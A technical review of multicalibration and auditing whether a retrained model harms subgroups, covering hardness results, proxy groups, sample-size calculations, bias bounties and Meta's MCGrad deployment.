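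Such families are useful when nobody can foresee which group will matter. In *Group-wise oracle-efficient algorithms for online multi-group learning*, Deng, Hsu and Liu mention medical datasets that include all patients for convenience, although the model matters only for sick patients whom a treatment might help. They point out that a guarantee for a rich family extends to groups that some rule in the family approximates well.

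For the no-harm condition, one can work out how good the approximation has to be. Suppose losses lie between 0 and 1, and a rule g′ in the family disagrees with the true group g on a share η of all cases. Then

L_g(new) − L_g(old) ≤ (μ(g′) × margin + η) / μ(g).

Suppose a group and the rule used to recognise it each cover 5% of cases, and they disagree on 0.5% of all cases. Harm to the group can then exceed the margin by up to 10 percentage points, so the rule for a small group has to be nearly exact.

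Hébert-Johnson and colleagues call a group computationally identifiable if some rule in a given family of rules determines who belongs to it from the available inputs. They hold the developer responsible for every group that someone could have identified efficiently beforehand, but not for groups that only the outcomes reveal.

A group can fail this test because the rule that defines it is too complex. Suppose a new model checks patients for ten symptoms, and does worse than the old one for patients with an odd number of them and better, by the same amount, for the rest. If the symptoms are independent and each occurs in half of patients, then in any group defined by nine or fewer of the symptoms, half the patients have an odd number, so the gains and losses cancel. A decision tree would need 1,024 leaves to isolate the harmed patients. A group can also fail because an input is missing. If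 a lender records only whether applicants live in a disadvantaged community, no rule can pick out the creditworthy applicants who live there.

### Why a rich family is hard to search

A computer can easily check 1,890 groups one by one. But 40 yes/no attributes give 3⁴⁰ intersections, about 12 billion billion, so an auditor needs a way to find a harmed group without listing them all. Kearns and colleagues proved that finding a group with an unusual acceptance rate or false-positive rate is as hard as "weak agnostic learning". In that problem, some rule in a given family predicts a set of labels better than chance, and the task is to find a rule that also beats chance, perhaps by a smaller margin. "Agnostic" means that the labels need not follow any rule exactly.

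A group with an unusual acceptance rate helps to predict whom the classifier accepts, so an auditor can treat the classifier's decisions as labels and look for a rule that predicts them. Conversely, any reliable auditing method can be used to solve this learning problem. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no algorithm can solve it in a reasonable time for all data, even when the rules are only linear thresholds or intersections of yes/no attributes.

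A short argument extends this result to updates. Suppose the old model always answers no, the new model always answers yes, and half of the true answers are yes. The update harms exactly the cases whose true answer is no. Now use membership of a group g to predict which cases these are. The error rate of this prediction is

1/2 − μ(g) × (L_g(new) − L_g(old)).

A group is a better predictor when its harm, weighted by its mass, is greater. A method that could always find harmed groups would also solve weak agnostic learning.

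Training has the same difficulty. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that learning a multicalibrated model is as hard as weak agnostic learning for the same family of groups. Under cryptographic assumptions, the time needed for some families grows at least as fast as some fixed power of the number of groups.

These are worst-case results, and ordinary learning methods often succeed on problems that are hard in theory. Suppose an auditor has such a method, one that finds the rule with the highest weighted score on a sample. Let d_i be the new model's loss minus the old model's on case i. The auditor then needs only one search, for the rule that maximises

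Σ g(x_i) × (d_i − margin).

If the maximum is positive, some group in the sample breaks the no-harm condition.

Measuring multicalibration error can be much harder. A model may predict too high for a group at some values and too low at others, so the auditor must consider every combination of directions. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) gives a method that needs 2^m searches for a model with m predicted values, or about a million when m is 20. Under a standard conjecture, no efficient method exists for some families of groups, even if each search is fast. A stricter measure, "swap" multicalibration error, allows a different group at each predicted value and needs only 2m searches, or 40 here. It is never smaller than the ordinary error, so it can serve as an upper bound. An auditor who only wants to know whether an update did harm can compare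 losses directly instead.

### Searching with ordinary learning methods

In practice, auditors use heuristics, which often work but come with no guarantee. Kearns and colleagues used linear regression to audit a model that predicted which of 1,994 US communities had high rates of violent crime. They fitted the regression to the low-crime communities, predicting the model's decisions from 18 attributes, mostly about race. Communities where the regression predicted many "high crime" decisions formed a group with many false alarms.

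They trained against this auditor and obtained a range of models, from one with an error rate of about 12% and an unfairness of 0.025 to one with an error rate of 21% and no unfairness that the auditor could find. Always predicting low crime would be wrong 30% of the time. Their unfairness measure multiplies the difference in false-positive rates by the share of all communities that are low-crime members of the group. A value of 0.025 could therefore mean a gap of 25 percentage points for a group whose low-crime members make up 10% of all communities.

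"No unfairness" here means only that the regression found none. A heuristic search can report evidence that a group is harmed, but it can't certify that the groups it didn't flag are unharmed. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) similarly notes that the groups an algorithm searches during training are not necessarily the groups for which the finished model is multicalibrated. The result also depends on when the algorithm stops.

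Tax and colleagues, who put multicalibration into use at Meta, report that many engineers struggle to say which groups matter. With their method, MCGrad, engineers instead name the features that matter, such as age and country. MCGrad then uses decision trees to look for combinations of feature values where the predictions are off. The researchers tested MCGrad on 11 public datasets, using small sets of groups that others had already defined. MCGrad was not given these groups, but it reduced multicalibration error on them by 54% on average, compared with 51% for a rival method that was given them.

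Naming features may therefore protect groups about as well as naming the groups themselves, if the groups are fairly large. By default, each leaf of MCGrad's trees must contain at least 160 training cases, so no single tree can isolate a smaller group.

### Discovering groups from errors

Researchers in a related field, error slice discovery, start from a model's mistakes and look for what those mistakes have in common. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines an error slice as a group whose loss exceeds the population's average by a set amount and whose members are similar enough for people to interpret. The search needs data that the model wasn't trained on, because deep networks make almost no mistakes on their training data. This approach can find failures that nobody thought to list, but it misses harm spread over cases with no recognisable common feature.

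The definition also needs to change when a model is updated. A group with a high loss under the new model may have had a higher one under the old model, and a group that does better than average may still do worse than it did before. A developer should therefore search for groups with a large difference between the two models' losses.

Groups discovered by a search need to be confirmed on fresh data, because an algorithm that tries thousands of combinations will find some that look bad by chance. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) reports groups that the search program SliceLine found among language models' errors. One of them, on a test of questions about long documents, had an error rate of 93%. It combined three properties: a relatively short document, a question that shared much of the document's wording, and few phrases naming particular things. The paper treats such groups as candidates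 and does not take a combination of many properties as evidence that each one contributes to the errors.

It is also hard to know how many failing groups these methods miss. *HiBug2* (2025) notes that the field has no standard evaluation and that researchers often build their own datasets. *CB-SLICE* (2026) tests methods on data where the failing groups are known. One of its measures counts how many of the ten most typical members of each discovered group belong to a known group, and keeps the best match. A method can get a perfect score without finding the known group's other members, and reporting spurious groups doesn't lower its score.

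### When nobody recorded the group

Developers often know which groups matter but not who belongs to them. They can then use a proxy, a rule ĝ that guesses membership from other information. For example, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding estimates race from surname and neighbourhood, and researchers have used it to audit lending.

Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues (2025), in *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups*, consider a developer who has inputs and outcomes but no group labels. Somebody else has inputs and group labels but no outcomes, trains the proxies, and reports the share of all cases that each one misclassifies, err(ĝ). Write V(g) for a model's calibration error in group g, weighted by the group's mass, and MSE for the model's mean squared error over all cases. Then

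V(g) ≤ V(ĝ) + min(err(ĝ), √(MSE × err(ĝ))).

The developer can compute everything on the right-hand side of the bound. The bound holds because using the proxy in place of the true group changes the calculation only for misclassified cases, each of which contributes at most 1. The square root is smaller when the model's squared error is lower than the proxy's error rate. The two datasets must come from the same population and the proxy's error rate must be accurate, but the bound holds whichever people the proxy misclassifies.

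The authors tested this on three datasets, hiding attributes that they actually had. They then adjusted decision-tree models to be multicalibrated on the proxy groups:

| What the model predicts | Hidden attribute | Bound before | Bound after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income over $50,000 (California) | Race | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Public health insurance (California) | Sex | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Fluid around the lungs (127,118 chest X-rays) | Race and sex | 0.42 | 0.13 |

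The adjustment reduced the bound every time, but the remainder was probably mostly proxy error. In the income data, the proxy for white women misclassified 12.2% of all cases, which by itself could account for nearly all of the final 0.13. Two better X-ray models already had bounds of 0.11 and 0.12, and further adjustment made almost no difference.

These figures are also of little use for small groups. V(g) can never exceed the group's share of cases, so a bound of 0.13 is automatically true for any group with less than 13% of cases. Each group has its own bound, which may be lower, but even a low proxy error can be misleading. The proxy for Black women in the income data misclassified only 2.7% of cases. If Black women made up 3% of the data, a proxy that put nobody in the group would do almost as well.

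The formula for approximate rules also applies to an update, with err(ĝ) as η. Suppose a group contains 5% of cases, and a proxy group of the same size misclassifies 1% of all cases. Even if the proxy group shows no harm, the true group's loss could have risen by 20 points. To limit the possible rise to one point, the proxy could misclassify at most one case in 2,000, so proxies are better suited to flagging harm than to ruling it out. If the two models' losses differ on fewer cases than the proxy misclassifies, that smaller share can replace η.

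### Groups as hidden clusters

In *Learning With Multi-Group Guarantees For Clusterable Subpopulations* (2024), Dai, Haghtalab and Zhao argue that fixed demographic categories only roughly capture the groups that matter. They instead treat groups as hidden clusters within the population, each with its own distribution of features. Each person comes from one cluster, but their features give only a probability of belonging to each.

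Dai and colleagues calibrate predictions against every clustering that is possible under their assumptions. The true clustering is among them, so the guarantee covers its clusters even though nobody identifies it. The clusters may overlap heavily, and the total calibration error after T cases grows in proportion to T^(1/2). An obvious alternative is to estimate the clusters first and then calibrate within each, but this works only if the clusters are far enough apart, and the total error grows as T^(2/3). After a million cases, ignoring constants, the average error per case is 0.001 with the first method and 0.01 with the second.

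They offer two ways of assigning a person's error to clusters. The first counts it only in the person's most likely cluster. The second divides it among the clusters according to the person's probability of belonging to each, which protects small clusters better.

The result depends on the strong assumptions that the features follow distributions of a known type, such as bell curves, and that the cluster affects the outcome only through the features. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply if people with identical records have different risks because they belong to different clusters. It also covers only calibration, so a developer would still have to check the new model's errors against the old model's predictions to rule out harm.

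### People the data leaves out

No audit can measure a model's loss on people who are absent from the data. A lender, for example, learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. If the old model refused nearly everyone in some community, the lender has few outcomes for judging a new model there. It can find such a gap by comparing its audit set with a census or its list of applicants, but only for attributes that appear in both the audit set and the other source. To measure the loss, it would then need new outcomes from that community.

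Other groups are present in the data, but no recorded feature distinguishes them. Suppose that 30% of the applicants with a certain credit record are seasonal workers, which the record doesn't mention. Of the seasonal workers, 80% would repay, compared with 30% of the others. The old model approves all these applicants and the new one refuses them all, so the error rate falls from 55% to 45% overall but rises from 20% to 80% for seasonal workers. Multicalibration cannot prevent this and no search of the lender's data can reveal it, because every rule g(x) gives all these applicants the same value. To discover the harm, someone would have to ask applicants about seasonal work.

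### Collecting the attribute or doing without it

Privacy is a good reason to limit the collection of sensitive attributes, and the law sometimes requires such limits. Bharti and colleagues cite the privacy rule of HIPAA, the US health-records law, which restricts access to such data. In other cases, organisations never collected the attribute because they thought it unnecessary. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues note that giving people special treatment because of a sensitive attribute can be illegal. A developer may therefore be allowed to measure a model's loss by race but not to let the model use race in its predictions.

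Leaving an attribute out of the records doesn't necessarily keep it private. In the X-ray experiment, a proxy trained to identify women from image features alone misclassified just 2.7% of patients. Proxies also reduce privacy because they assign people to sensitive groups without asking them.

Recorded attributes are much better than proxies for a no-harm test. The test needs them only for the audit set, and neither the model nor the developer has to receive them. In the set-up that Kearns and colleagues use, the auditor sees only the sensitive attributes, the true outcomes and the model's decisions. An independent auditor could therefore ask a sample of users for their attributes, with consent, and score both models without passing individual answers to the developer. This intrudes less than recording every user's attributes, and it avoids the 20 points of uncertainty in the proxy example.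 Its main weakness is that people who agree to answer may differ from those who refuse, and the audit can't show how the update affects those who refuse.

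## How much data the guarantee needs

A developer who promises no harm to 100 listed groups needs about 5,200 cases from each group, if the margin is two percentage points and retraining changes whether the model is right in one case in ten. Checking every group that a simple rule can define takes far more data, because the developer must also rule out harm to groups that nobody has named. Learning a model that is multicalibrated over the groups has separate and often larger data requirements, but a developer can keep the no-harm promise without it.

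### Checking a fixed list

Both models run on the same cases, so the developer can subtract the old model's loss from the new model's on each case. For a loss that counts errors, the difference is 1 for a negative flip, −1 for a positive flip and 0 otherwise. Its variance, σ², is almost exactly the share of cases that flip in either direction. The average difference over n members of a group has a standard error of σ/√n.

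Let α′ be the accepted chance of certifying a group whose true harm equals the margin. The developer then certifies a group only if the average difference is below margin − z_α′ × σ/√n, where z_α′ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α′. A group whose loss hasn't changed passes with probability 1 − β (the test's power) if this cut-off lies z_β standard errors above zero. Solving for n gives

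n = (z_α′ + z_β)² × σ² / margin².

Suppose the developer accepts a 5% chance of wrongly certifying any of 100 groups. Dividing this equally gives α′ = 0.0005 and z_α′ = 3.29. For 90% power, z_β = 1.28. If 10% of cases change correctness and the margin is 0.02, n is 4.57² × 0.10/0.0004, or about 5,200 members per group. If a group contains 1% of users, a random sample must have about 520,000 cases to include that many. The table shows what happens when one assumption changes:

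| Change to the example | Members needed per group |
|---|---|
| None | 5,200 |
| 1 group instead of 100 | 2,100 |
| 1,890 groups | 7,100 |
| 1 million groups | 10,900 |
| 26% of cases change correctness | 13,600 |
| Margin of 1 point | 20,900 |
| New model is really 1 point worse for the group | 20,900 |
| New model is really 1 point better for the group | 2,300 |

The number of groups has little effect on how much data is needed. The margin and the update's real effect matter much more, because a group that has lost one point is hard to distinguish from one that has lost two.

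With 90% power for each group, about ten of 100 unchanged groups would fail by chance. If the developer releases the model only when every group passes, it can test each group at the 5% level, because a model that harms some group too much still has to pass that group's test. But each test then needs 99.9% power for all 100 groups to pass nine times out of ten. The two changes nearly cancel, and the count becomes 5,600.

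The share of cases that change correctness varies a lot. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) measured it in 1,707 comparisons between language models and compressed versions of them. The median was 12%, and the middle half of the comparisons ranged from 6.4% to 22.5%. In the example, that range would require between 3,300 and 11,800 members per group. The share can be higher for a new generation of a model, as in the update from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 that Sheng and Lu studied, where about 26% of answers changed correctness.

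The number of questions needed depends more on how common these flips are than on how difficult the test is. For one comparison at a margin of two points, with 5% error and 80% power, Singh calculates that the hard science benchmark GPQA needs 749 questions and the easier MMLU needs 2,164. MMLU needs more because compression typically changed whether an answer was correct on 14% of its questions, compared with 4.8% for GPQA. Over all benchmarks, the figure is 1,855 if both models answer the same questions and 7,722 if the developer scores them on separate samples.

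Standard calculators can lead users to choose a sample size that is too small. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes users who take the sample size for one model in an unpaired comparison and reduce it to allow for the correlation between the models. This leaves out the other model's variance, so the result is half the correct sample size, which is 1,028 in the paper's example.

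The formula also assumes independent cases. If each patient contributes five visits, and the loss differences for visits by the same patient have a correlation of 0.2, the usual correction multiplies the required number of visits by 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8. The developer then needs about 9,400 visits from about 1,900 patients. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) derives sample sizes for non-inferiority tests on such clustered data.

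The formula also relies on a normal approximation, which *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) finds unreliable below a few hundred cases, even in paired comparisons. With a margin of ten points, the subgroup in the example would need only 209 members, and the model's correctness would change on about 21 of them. An exact or Bayesian method would be safer at that size.

### Seeking out small groups

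If the developer can recognise a group's members in advance, it can sample 5,200 of them directly instead of drawing 520,000 random users. One case can also count towards several groups. An audit set with 5,200 people from each of six racial categories has 31,200 cases. If the developer balances that set by sex, age band and region, the same people can supply enough members of those groups too. But if the 100 groups don't overlap and each contains 1% of users, the developer needs 520,000 cases whether it samples each group directly or draws users at random.

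Deliberate sampling changes the mix of people inside larger groups. If an audit set contains too many older women, the developer has to give them less weight when estimating the loss for all women, which widens the interval.

Labels are often the most expensive part of an audit. To compare error rates, the developer needs them only for cases where the two models disagree, because models that give the same answer are either both right or both wrong. With a yes/no classifier, the 5,200 cases in the example would need only about 520 labels.

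### Rare failures

When failures are so rare that an audit may find none, the developer can use a simpler calculation called the rule of three. A model that fails with probability p produces n clean cases in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls below 5% once n exceeds about 3/p. The developer therefore needs 30,000 clean cases to exclude a failure rate above 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. This also establishes the no-harm condition with a margin of 1 in 10,000, because the old model's failure rate cannot be below zero.

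The rule also applies within groups. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes its use in drug safety for subgroups defined by age and gender. Each group needs its own 30,000 cases, so a random sample would need three million cases to include enough from a group that makes up 1% of users. Keeping the overall error at 5% across 100 groups raises the requirement to 76,000 cases per group, all without a failure. For a single group, one failure raises the requirement from 30,000 cases to about 47,000.

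Public safety tests are much smaller than this. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a model that gives a harmful output to 1 in 1,000 prompts on average would have a 73% chance of giving none on the 313 prompts of the StrongREJECT benchmark. The largest suite it reviews has 2,100 prompts, and a result with no harmful outputs excludes only rates above about 1 in 700. If those prompts were spread evenly over ten groups, the same result would exclude only rates above 1.4% in each group.

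If both models sometimes fail, the developer has to use the earlier formula to compare their failure rates. Suppose each model fails on 1 case in 1,000, the two fail on different cases, and the margin is 1 in 2,000. Even a single group then needs about 69,000 members.

### Checking every group in a rich family

A rich family may contain infinitely many groups, so the developer can't divide a 5% error among them. But many different rules pick out the same members of an audit set. The rules in a family with VC dimension d (a measure of its complexity) can pick out at most (en/d)^d different subsets of n cases, where e ≈ 2.718. For linear threshold rules on 18 inputs, d is 19, so 10,000 cases give at most about 10⁶⁰ subsets. Unrestricted rules could produce 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹⁰. The amount of data needed depends on the logarithm of the number of subsets, which grows roughly in proportion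 to d.

*An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth, 2022) states a bound of this kind, adapted from Kearns and colleagues. For two fixed models, it implies that about d/η² cases, ignoring constants and logarithms, are enough to estimate μ(g) times the change in loss to within η for every group at once. To detect a two-point harm in a group with 1% of cases, η must be 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002. With d = 19, that requires 475 million cases, about 900 times as many as for a fixed list of 100 groups.

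Much of this increase comes from a cautious bound that uses only the range of the losses and ignores their variance. The variance is low in the example because only 0.1% of all cases are in the group and have predictions that change between correct and incorrect. Bounds that use the variance can reduce the leading term to about 475,000, though constants and logarithms probably multiply that by ten or more.

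A method that needs less data is to search half of the audit set for the group with the greatest apparent harm and test only that group on the other half. This requires only about 2,100 members of the group. Like any such search, it can detect harm but cannot certify that the other groups are unharmed.

An outside auditor may want to measure a model's multicalibration error instead of comparing losses. Okoroafor proves that about (d + m)/ε² cases are enough to estimate the ordinary error to within ε for a model with m predicted values. The same approach needs about md/ε² cases for the stricter swap error. With d = 19, m = 20 and ε = 0.01, that is 390,000 cases for the ordinary error and 3.8 million for the swap error, ignoring constants and logarithms.

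The ordinary error needs less data because it involves a single group. The auditor must also allow for 2^m combinations of over- and underprediction, but the logarithm of that number adds only about m. For the swap error, the auditor must allow for m separate choices of group, one for each predicted value. However, the swap error takes far fewer searches to compute. Okoroafor also gives a compromise that takes fewer than 80 searches and estimates the ordinary error to within a factor of about 4.5, plus ε. The proven minimum amounts of data are lower, of order √d/ε² and √(md)/ε², so methods that need less data may exist.

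### Learning a multicalibrated model

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) establishes how many examples a learner needs to bring the summed, mass-weighted multicalibration error down to ε. If the number of groups may grow as a fixed power of 1/ε, the learner needs on the order of ε⁻³ examples, up to logarithmic factors, or a million at ε = 0.01 before constants. On the same measure, the original algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues needed about ε⁻⁷ examples, or 10¹⁴ at ε = 0.01.

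For a fixed number of groups, on the order of ε⁻² examples are enough. The overlaps among k groups divide the population into at most 2^k cells, and the learner can estimate the average outcome in every cell from about 2^k/ε² examples in total. At ε = 0.01, this approach needs fewer examples than the general method only for six groups or fewer, unless many of the cells are empty.

The proof that ε⁻³ is necessary constructs a problem that no learner can solve with fewer examples. The problem has about 1/ε equally common types of case, ordered by increasing true risk. Hidden choices shift the risk levels up or down by about ε. The groups are patterns over the types, and a small number of them can be combined to approximate any split between lower-risk and higher-risk types.

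Because the risks rise steadily, any given prediction is too high for the types below some cut and too low for those above it. Both errors show up within the groups, so they can't cancel out in a multicalibrated model. Its predictions must therefore be close to the true risks for most types, and someone could work out the hidden choices from them. Telling whether a type's risk is shifted up or down by ε takes about 1/ε² examples of that type, so 1/ε types take about ε⁻³ examples in total. The paper makes this last step precise with Fano's inequality, which limits how reliably anyone can identify one of many possible distributions from a sample.

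These groups are artificial, so a real family may need fewer examples. The requirement can also be higher. Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties*, prove that a model predicting k linked statistics, each defined relative to the ones before it, needs about ε^−(k+2) examples when k is at least two. For example, predicting a mean and the average absolute deviation from it takes about ε⁻⁴ examples, and predicting a mean, variance and skewness takes about ε⁻⁵.

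Small groups also need a stricter tolerance, because the error is weighted by the group's share of cases. *A Unifying Perspective on Multicalibration* (Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao, 2023) tightens the tolerance in proportion to the square root of that share, which multiplies the number of examples needed by about 1/ε. For ε = 0.001 and a group with 1% of cases, the largest bias allowed in any band of predictions falls from ten points to one.

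Until recently, every method that reached ε⁻³ produced a randomised model, which could give two identical people different predictions. Removing the randomness is hard because fixing the predictions can make the model poorly calibrated. Suppose half of all cases never have the outcome and half always do. A model gives each case in the first half a prediction of 1/3 with probability 2/3 and a prediction of 2/3 with probability 1/3. For the second half, it swaps these probabilities. The model is perfectly calibrated, because a third of the cases given 1/3 have the outcome, as do two thirds of those given 2/3. But if the developer fixes one of these two predictions for each half, the calibration error is at least 1/6.

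In *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, Noarov and Roth (2026) solve this by using the training data to estimate the outcome rate for inputs that recur and keeping predictions for those inputs close to the estimates. Their deterministic model needs about (1/ε + log|G|)/ε² examples, where |G| is the number of groups. The best earlier rate for a deterministic model was about ε⁻⁶. At ε = 0.01, going from 1,890 groups to a million raises the number of examples their model needs from about 1.08 million to only 1.14 million, ignoring constant factors.

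The same paper has a result that is more useful for a no-harm promise. If a developer needs only a finite list of averages of the form E[a(x, p(x)) · (p(x) − y)] to be within a tolerance ε of zero, the number of examples needed is about ε⁻² times the logarithm of the list's length. This rate covers omniprediction, given a suitably limited set of losses and competitors, and the two checks that prevent harm in squared error. For a group with 5% of cases and a margin of 0.01, those checks require a tolerance of 0.000125, which takes 6.4 × 10⁷ examples before logarithms and constants. Full multicalibration at that tolerance would take 5 × 10¹¹.

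The ε⁻³ methods described so far list all the groups, or a large enough set of representatives, which is impractical for very rich families. Okoroafor's algorithm instead searches the family with an ordinary learning method, but it needs about d/ε³ examples, while methods that list the groups need only about ε⁻³ + d/ε². For d = 19 and ε = 0.01, searching needs about 19 million examples and listing needs about 1.2 million. When d is at least about 1/ε (and at most a fixed power of 1/ε), no method that relies on a reasonable number of searches can do much better than d/ε³. For some families, learning a multicalibrated model by searching is still computationally easier than measuring the ordinary error of a finished model.

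A developer can keep a no-harm promise without any of these learning guarantees. It can train the new model by any method, compare it with the old one on an audit set, and keep the old one if the new one fails. The promise then requires only as much data as checking the groups does.

### Why worst-case bounds are so large

In a bias bounty, outsiders submit groups that a model serves badly, along with better models for those groups, and the organiser adopts the submissions that succeed on held-out data. Globus-Harris and colleagues prove that, with probability 1 − δ, no group already adopted ends up worse than under any earlier version by more than ε/μ(g). For up to U submissions, the number of held-out cases must be at least

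65 × ln(2(U + 8/ε³)/δ) / ε³.

For U = 1,000, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.015, the bound is about 3.5 × 10⁸ cases. With that many cases, the guarantee limits the harm to three points for a group with half of all users. It gives no protection to a group with 1% of users, because ε/μ(g) is then 1.5 and the loss can't exceed 1. Limiting the harm to two points for the 1% group requires ε = 0.0002, which raises the bound to about 2.5 × 10¹⁴ cases, or roughly 30,000 for every person alive.

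The proof uses 32 × ln(2/δ)/ε² cases for a single comparison chosen in advance, or about three billion here. The normal formula for one group gives about 210,000 random cases. The proof needs more because it requires measuring the group's weighted change in loss to within ε/4, which multiplies the count by 16, and doesn't use the low variance, which multiplies it by up to 1,000.

The remaining factor of about 85,000 protects against overfitting to the held-out data. Participants see which submissions succeed and can adapt their next ones, so the proof has to cover every sequence of decisions with up to 2/ε = 10,000 acceptances. If the organiser stopped after 15 acceptances, the same argument would require about 10¹¹ cases.

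Globus-Harris and colleagues used far less data in their experiments. Their census datasets had 22,000 to 197,000 records, and they held out 20% of each. Even the largest held-out set, with about 39,000 cases, would support an ε of only about 0.25 under their theorem. Errors on the held-out data didn't rise for groups that the algorithm had already adopted, but this is weak evidence about new cases because the algorithm used the same data to decide which changes to accept.

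They also ran a bounty with 83 students, without the protection against overfitting. One team's accepted changes included one that produced a gain of 0.32 points for a group that made up 5.3% of cases. Even if only 2% of the group's answers changed, reliably detecting a gain this small would take about 17,000 members of the group, so it may have been due to chance.

For a fixed list of groups and a fresh audit set, the normal formula is a good approximation if the samples are large enough. Reusing the audit set is riskier. A developer who compares 20 candidate models, all chosen before seeing any results, can correct for the reuse by raising the number of members per group from 5,200 to about 7,100. If the developer uses each result to design the next candidate, that correction no longer holds, and the new model may pass because it fits the audit set rather than because it is safe for the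 group.

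## Training the new model so that groups keep their gains

A developer can keep the no-harm promise by rejecting every new model that harms a group, but then nobody gets the new model's improvements. Three training procedures are meant to avoid this. The developer can correct the retrained model where its predictions are biased, patch the old model only where a replacement does better, or train the new model using the old model's loss in each group as a baseline. Patching has the strongest guarantee, but the system needs each person's group membership when it makes a prediction, and the developer has to keep old models running.

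### Correcting biased predictions

The original multicalibration algorithm, by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, starts from a finished model and repeatedly searches for a group and a predicted value at which the average outcome differs from the prediction. Each time it finds one, it shifts the prediction for those cases to remove the difference. It stops when it finds no difference above a set tolerance.

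Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*, write this step in a more general form. A test function c gives each case a number between −1 and 1, which can depend on the case's record and on the model's current prediction f. Suppose the average of c · (y − f) is γ instead of zero. Replacing f with f + γc then lowers the average squared error by

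2γ² − γ² · E[c²] ≥ γ².

Squared error can't fall below zero, so the algorithm makes at most 1/γ² corrections, or 10,000 if it ignores biases below 0.01. The earlier example of a group with 5% of cases used a tolerance of 0.000125, which raises the limit to 64 million.

Each correction lowers the average error, but it can harm an overlapping group. Suppose a model predicts 0.5 for every patient. Half of the rural patients are under 65 and have a true rate of 0.9, while the other half are older and have a true rate of 0.5. The average true rate among rural patients is 0.7, so the algorithm moves all their predictions to 0.7. Their average squared error falls from 0.25 to 0.21, but it rises from 0.25 to 0.29 for the older half, whose predictions had matched their true rate.

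Further corrections can undo this harm if the family also contains the over-65s. If their true rate is 0.5 everywhere, only half of the older patients with a prediction of 0.7 have the outcome, so the algorithm moves their predictions back to 0.5. That leaves only the younger rural patients at 0.7, and a third correction moves their predictions to 0.9. But if the family contains only the rural patients, the algorithm stops after the first correction and leaves the older ones worse off.

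This procedure uses the old model only if the developer adds that model's predictions to the tests, as the no-harm bound for squared error requires. Some corrections then add a multiple of the old prediction to the new one, which restores some of the information about a group from the old model.

### Whether correction helps in practice

Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on nine datasets of tables, images and text, with 10 to 20 overlapping groups in each. They compared the results with ordinary training and simple recalibration methods such as Platt scaling, which adjusts all predictions with a single S-shaped curve. For simple neural networks on the tabular data, multicalibration did not improve the worst group's calibration. Platt scaling and similar methods sometimes did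 nearly as well as multicalibration and used a fraction of the computation.

Correction was more useful for large image and language models, but the results depended heavily on the algorithm's settings, and poor settings led to overfitting. Correction also requires labelled cases that could otherwise be used to train the model.

Błasiok and colleagues prove a theorem suggesting why ordinary training can be enough. If a network fails a test that a small network of k nodes can compute, a slightly larger network could include the correction and have a lower loss. As networks grow, the lowest achievable loss can drop noticeably only a limited number of times, so at most sizes the network with the lowest squared error already passes all such tests. If k nodes are enough to compute both the old model's prediction and membership of the group, passing these tests rules out harm to that group.

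The theorem is too weak to guarantee that an update makes no subgroup worse. For a tolerance of √α, it allows up to (k + 2)/α exceptional network sizes. At a tolerance of 0.000125, that is 64 million exceptions for each node of the small network. The theorem also assumes that training finds the best network of its size, and Błasiok and colleagues warn against concluding that "fairness comes for free".

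### MCGrad at Meta

MCGrad, which Tax and colleagues deployed at Meta, makes many corrections at once. In each round it fits a series of small decision trees to the model's remaining errors, with the model's current prediction as an extra input. A tree can then pick out, for example, users under 25 in one country whose predictions lie between 0.6 and 0.7. Correcting these predictions can expose new biases, so MCGrad starts another round with the updated predictions as input.

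MCGrad stops when the average log loss on held-out cases, which penalises confident mistakes most heavily, no longer falls. If the first round raises this loss, MCGrad leaves the original model unchanged. This rule prevents the average loss on those cases from rising, but the loss for an individual group can still rise.

To prevent overfitting, MCGrad also requires the sum of f(1 − f) over the training cases in a leaf to be at least 20, where f is the predicted probability. This limits what it can do about rare outcomes, because a leaf needs about 2,000 cases to reach 20 when predictions are around 1%, compared with 80 when they are around 50% (though every leaf needs at least 160 anyway).

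Tax and colleagues measured multicalibration error on 11 public datasets, over a large set of automatically generated groups. MCGrad reduced the error by 56% on average, compared with 12% for the best alternative. Limiting MCGrad to one round more than doubled the error on six of the datasets. The full method ran for 35 rounds on one dataset.

These results are much more favourable than those of Hansen and colleagues, perhaps because the starting model was a logistic regression. Even the logistic regression with the lowest possible loss can be miscalibrated, so MCGrad might have more to correct in it than in a neural network.

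The production tests used stronger starting models. On one of Meta's platforms, Tax and colleagues replaced Platt scaling with MCGrad in 27 models in live use, all made of boosted decision trees. In live comparisons, 24 of the new versions did significantly better, and Meta adopted them. On another platform, MCGrad improved log loss for 88.7% of 120 models, and for 80.3% of 65 models in a later period.

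In the later period, a tenth of the models lost at least 4.85% on the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a model picks out positive cases. When Tax and colleagues examined a sample of the models that got worse, they mostly found mistakes in how engineers had specified the training and test data. All these production figures are averages over a model's users, so they are good evidence that correction seldom reduces overall performance, but they don't show whether some groups lost.

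Haimovich, Linder and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting*, prove that this kind of repeated correction converges. Their proof covers squared error and assumes that each round finds the best available combination of trees. In the standard version, the training error never rises from one round to the next. The smallest change between successive rounds shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds, and the remaining multicalibration error on the training data is at most proportional to that change. Halving the bound therefore takes four times as many rounds. On five public datasets, the changes shrank faster than the bound requires, by a roughly constant factor per round.

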